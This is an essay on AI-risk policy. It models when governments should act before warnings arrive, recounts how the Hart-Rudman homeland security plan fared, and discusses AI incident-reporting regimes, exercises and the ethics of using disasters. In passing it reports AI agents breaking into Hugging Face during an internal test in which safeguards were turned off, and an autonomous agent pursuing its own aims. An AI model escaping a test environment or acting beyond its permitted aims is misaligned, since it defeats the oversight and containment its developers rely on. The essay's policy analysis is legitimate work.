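The choice between acting and waiting depends on a few quantities, and writing them down shows where people disagree. Suppose a danger is real with probability q, and if it is real and nobody acts, it does harm D. Acting costs C and averts a share e of the harm. If the danger is real and the government waits, there is a chance p that a warning arrives in time and the government heeds it, then acts at the same cost and with the same effect.

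A government that acts now pays C for certain and may still suffer the harm that its action can't avert. Its expected cost is

C + q(1 − e)D.

A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real, it either gets a timely warning and acts, or suffers the full harm. Its expected cost is

qp[C + (1 − e)D] + q(1 − p)D.

Acting now is better when the first total is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

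q(1 − p)eD > C(1 − qp).

The left side is the harm that early action prevents in cases where no timely warning would have come. The right side is the cost of acting, reduced slightly because a government that waited might have had to act anyway.

Suppose the danger has a one in ten chance of being real (q = 0.1), the harm would be 1,000 units, and action costs 10 units and averts half the harm (e = 0.5). Acting now then has an expected cost of 60 units, whatever the chance of a warning.

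| Chance of a heeded, timely warning (p) | Harm averted by acting early | Extra cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 9.5 | 75.5 | Act |
| 0.7 | 15 | 9.3 | 65.7 | Act |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.1 | 55.9 | Wait |

Acting and waiting are equally good choices when p, the chance of responding to a warning in time, is about 0.82. People who agree about the size of the danger can therefore disagree about what to do because they differ in whether they trust governments to notice a warning. In the two main illustrations of the race between warnings and catastrophe, the chance of responding in time is 0.72 and 0.22, and both values would favour acting.

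The result also depends heavily on q. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the risk at about 0.1 percent. If q is that low and p is 0.7, acting is worthwhile only if the harm is at least about 6,700 times the cost. The harm of human extinction might exceed the cost of a reporting rule by that much, but that answer comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, and nobody has data for either.

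The model assumes that acting after a warning works as well as acting now, but a later remedy may be better informed or more rushed. It also assumes that warnings are always true and harm nobody, but a government that waits may respond to a false alarm, and a real warning may be an event that kills people. The model treats the costs as known, but Narayanan and Kapoor think officials can't be sure even whether a restriction on AI would reduce the danger or increase it. Finally, experts don't choose for the government, and acting now may not be an option.

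The model also treats action as a single step. A measure with a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the effect gets the same answer as the full measure, so a low cost alone does not justify a rule. But some measures raise the chance of a timely warning. In the example, raising this chance, p, from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the expected cost of waiting from 65.7 to 60.8. A reporting system that did this would be worth up to 4.9 units to a government determined to wait, even if it averted no harm directly.

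The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes another compromise. Companies and governments can agree in advance on the measures they will take if particular evidence of danger appears, or agree that a developer must show a model is safe before releasing it. The first approach shortens the delay after a warning and lets a government put off most of the burden until then, but it works only if people notice the evidence and keep the promise.

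### Proposals drafted before the event

Experts who can't get a measure adopted now can at least have it ready. The plan for an American homeland security agency is a good test of this advice, because it was complete, and the White House had set it aside, before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Defense Secretary William Cohen created a commission in 1998 under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In September 1999 its members predicted that Americans would die on American soil, "possibly in large numbers". Hart testified that their final report, issued on 31 January 2001, made 50 recommendations, all unanimous (*Testimony of Gary Hart*, 2001). *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, April 2001) describes the main one, which was to turn the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief, into a National Homeland Security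 Agency with a head of cabinet rank. The Customs Service, Border Patrol and Coast Guard would join it.

The commission got more of a hearing than people tend to remember. The Los Angeles Times' *New Anti-Terror Cabinet Agency Urged* reported the proposal straight away, Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill in March, and the U.S. Senate held a hearing on 3 April (*Homeland Defense*, 2001). But most journalists ignored the subject. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*, the *Washington Post* columnist Richard Cohen admits that an acquaintance on one of the terrorism commissions kept asking to speak to him and he never did, partly because he was busy with the Clinton scandal. Hart recalls in *Unheeded Warnings* that President Bush and Vice President Cheney chose not to meet the commissioners, who briefed three other senior officials instead. He warned one of them,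 Condoleezza Rice, again on 6 September. Two days after the attacks, Salon's *We predicted it* (2001) reported that the administration had put the recommendations aside.

Even after the attacks, Bush did not immediately adopt the commission's proposal. He set up a small office in the White House and resisted creating a department. According to the Wilson Center, his budget director argued that a department answerable to Congress would put the war on terrorism in the hands of "a committee of 535 people". Bush changed his mind in June 2002 and proposed a department. *Homeland security reorganization reflects longstanding concerns* (Government Executive, 2002) quotes a former member of the commission's staff calling the plan "an almost complete endorsement of Hart-Rudman". Congress created the department that November.

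The written plan therefore mattered, although the president did not support it until nine months after the attacks. Congress did not adopt all of it. The commission had asked for a special body in Congress to oversee homeland security, and the official inquiry into the attacks asked for something similar in 2004. Welder and Kwon, in *There's just one Department of Homeland Security*, found oversight still divided among many committees 20 years later. The president gave up little by merging agencies, but a single committee would have taken power from the chairs of the others. In 2026, some incoming committee leaders objected to a special AI panel for the same reason.

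The plan would probably not have prevented the attacks even if Bush had adopted it on the day it appeared. The new agency would have had only seven months to organise, and the commission did not want it to run counter-terrorism or collect intelligence. Drafting a plan in advance gives experts more say over the response to an event but does not protect anyone from the event itself, so it is little use against a catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller one.

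### Remedies adopted in a hurry

The department that Congress created was much larger than the planned agency, absorbing 22 agencies when the commission had named four as the core. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the merger produced a dysfunctional organisation, and the "disaster" in the title of his paper *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006) is the reorganisation. Haste was only part of the cause. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that presidents use reorganisations to increase their control over agencies, including functions that have little to do with the stated purpose.

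However, the original plan included two of the department's disputed features, the transfers of the Coast Guard and FEMA. Cuellar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* describes pressure on the Coast Guard's environmental and safety work after the move, which a group of legislators had foreseen and tried to prevent. Birkland asks why FEMA was moved at all, since it had generally performed well and was not to blame for the attacks. Many people blamed the merger for FEMA's response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, though the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged many of the criticisms unfounded. Writing a plan early does not help much if only its supporters read it, and the seven months between the report and the attacks would have been enough for someone to check how these choices would affect the agencies' other duties.

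Katrina then led to demands for another reorganisation. Weitz (2006) warned in *FEMA, DHS, and Katrina* that changing the structure again without studying it first could easily make matters worse.

Legislators can limit the damage from a hasty law by giving it an expiry date. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The expiry date made Congress debate the powers, but by then agencies were using them, and supporters could point to investigations that relied on them. Experts who draft AI proposals could ask for something stricter, such as an independent review whose findings Congress must vote on.

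### Reporting and investigating near misses

Near misses provide evidence without victims if somebody records them. In aviation, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

The new laws mostly require developers to report harm. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, but it defines serious incidents mainly by harm that has already occurred. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so both states' definitions leave out losses of control that hurt nobody.

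Gomez, Harré and colleagues explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) why it works badly to make AI companies report incidents only after confirmed harm. A company may see its model help someone towards a biological weapon, but it can't see what that person does next, so it may never have to report the incident. The World Health Organization handles a similar problem by requiring governments to notify it of even a single case of smallpox.

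The researchers also tested eight criteria of their own, including one for near misses, on ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents qualified for international action, two qualified for an alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves label a near miss. An incident in which an autonomous agent pursued its own aims qualified only for an alert. Writing a rule that catches near misses is hard even for people who set out to do so.

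Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposes a more ambitious design in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would write down why the model poses no serious threat to national security. It might claim, for example, that the model can't help a person without security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anybody, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then examine the model, find the cause and require other developers to fix the same fault.

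Each part of the proposal has a precedent in American rules for nuclear power, aviation or biological research. But the proposal covers only models released to the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models in an internal test, so it would not have covered that breach. Ortega notes that the same approach could extend to internal use. After July 2026, that extension looks more urgent than the rules for released models.

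Trivial reports can overwhelm reviewers. Companies also have a reason not to look too closely for dangers, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, lawyers commonly advise them against recording dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which should push companies towards better practice. The aviation approach encourages candour by separating investigation from blame. A government can't easily apply both approaches to the same document, but it could keep near-miss reports out of court and let victims use everything else.

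The remaining doubt is whether anyone could learn enough from the reports. Airlines fly so often that investigators can check whether a type of near miss precedes crashes. AI has no record of catastrophes to compare incidents with, and developers often can't say why a model misbehaved. Reports would still show whether incidents were becoming more frequent or more serious. Officials now learn this largely from companies' announcements and the press.

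### Exercises and scenarios

Exercises are meant to give officials the experience of a disaster before one happens, but the results have been mixed. In July 2004 American officials practised responding to an imagined hurricane that flooded New Orleans. They were still working on the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. It had not acted on many of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived. The official inquiry later found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning assumed influenza.

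An exercise called Dark Winter may have had more effect. In June 2001 former officials simulated a smallpox attack on American cities, with the former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. One of the organisers later recalled briefing Vice President Cheney on it shortly after the September 11 attacks, and the government soon ordered enough vaccine for the whole country. The exercise was at most one influence among several, though, because anthrax letters killed five Americans that autumn. The September 11 attacks had also made Cheney receptive before he was briefed.

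Written scenarios can reach officials with fewer resources. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the result. The next month, Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. The administration continued to oppose binding rules for AI.

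None of these was an experiment, so they can't show what officials would have done otherwise. The closest to a measurement is the Schiffs' email test with state legislators, in which stories attracted more interest but nobody tracked votes. Organisers could do better at little expense by inviting more officials than they have places for, choosing among them by lot, and comparing what those chosen later say, fund and vote for with what those who weren't chosen do.

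The main danger of a scenario is that whoever writes it decides what officials will fear. Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, so its participants learned about influenza. An AI exercise about a terrorist using a chatbot would direct attention to misuse, and one about a Chinese breakthrough would strengthen the case for developing AI faster. Using several scenarios written by people who disagree would reduce this problem but make each scenario less memorable.

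### Direct persuasion

Hart's experience shows that experts can have access to senior officials without quickly getting a law passed. He and his colleagues were well connected, agreed with one another, and met the secretaries of state and defence. They also got a Senate hearing, but no law passed until people had died. Campaigners who brief British lawmakers on AI have collected many signatures, but no binding rule has followed there either.

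Scientists who warned about the ozone layer had more success partly because the first remedy was cheap and the law allowed action without proof. AI experts can look for similar openings, such as an agency with unused powers or a measure that companies already follow voluntarily. Agreement among experts helps but is not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan observed that people on both sides of the AI risk debate support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these measures.

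Experts also have to decide how to present themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American regulators, uses an older distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers. An issue advocate brings evidence that supports a particular policy, while an honest broker describes a wider range of options and the state of the science, including its inconvenient parts. An advocate is more likely to get a specific clause into a bill, but a broker is more likely to keep her access when the government changes, which matters if the danger is a decade away.

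The same person can rarely be both a neutral adviser and a campaigner for long. An official who hears a briefing and then reads the speaker's petition will reasonably discount the briefing. Organisations can have some people publish assessments and others campaign, as long as those who publish are free to report findings that hurt the campaign. In either role, experts who treat every odd laboratory result as proof that AI is out of control will give officials who check their claims a reason to ignore the next warning.

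### The ethics of hoping for a disaster and using one

Someone who thinks a small disaster would prevent a larger one may come to want it. It is defensible to prefer, as Carlsmith does with warning shots, that an accident come early if one must come. Wanting an accident to happen is different, because its victims would not have agreed to serve as a lesson, and because the lesson usually isn't learned anyway.

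An expert who discovers that a hospital's AI system is about to fail has to say so, even if the failure would make headlines and a quiet repair would not. Keeping silent would make her partly responsible for any deaths that followed. If anyone found out, it would also ruin her cause, because opponents could say that she hoped for the disasters she warned about. People who predict a disaster gain standing when it happens. This gives them a conflict of interest, and they should expect others to notice it.

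Controlled demonstrations avoid much of this problem, because researchers can show officials what a system does in a sealed environment without putting anyone at risk. They need to be sure the environment is sealed, though, because the Hugging Face breach began as a test.

Using a disaster that has already happened is easier to justify. Victims and their families often want it to lead to change, as Megan Garcia did after her son's death, and a government that waits for feelings to cool may not act at all. Being honest about how the disaster relates to the policy matters more than the timing. Kefauver's rule that drugs be proven effective had little to do with thalidomide, but his bill also dealt with safety, and anyone could read it. By contrast, the Bush administration used the September 11 attacks to argue for invading Iraq, which had played no part in them.

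Some AI safety advocates now advise one another to publicise the incidents that best support the policies they already want. This is effective and common in politics, but it is also a form of the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues criticise in companies. An expert who publicises the breach at Hugging Face should be equally ready to say that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, and whether her proposal would have covered the breach.

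To guard against her own bias, an expert could publish in advance which incidents would make her more worried, what response she would recommend to each, and which results would make her less worried. If capable agents then worked in hospitals and banks for several years without a serious loss of control, she would have to report that too.
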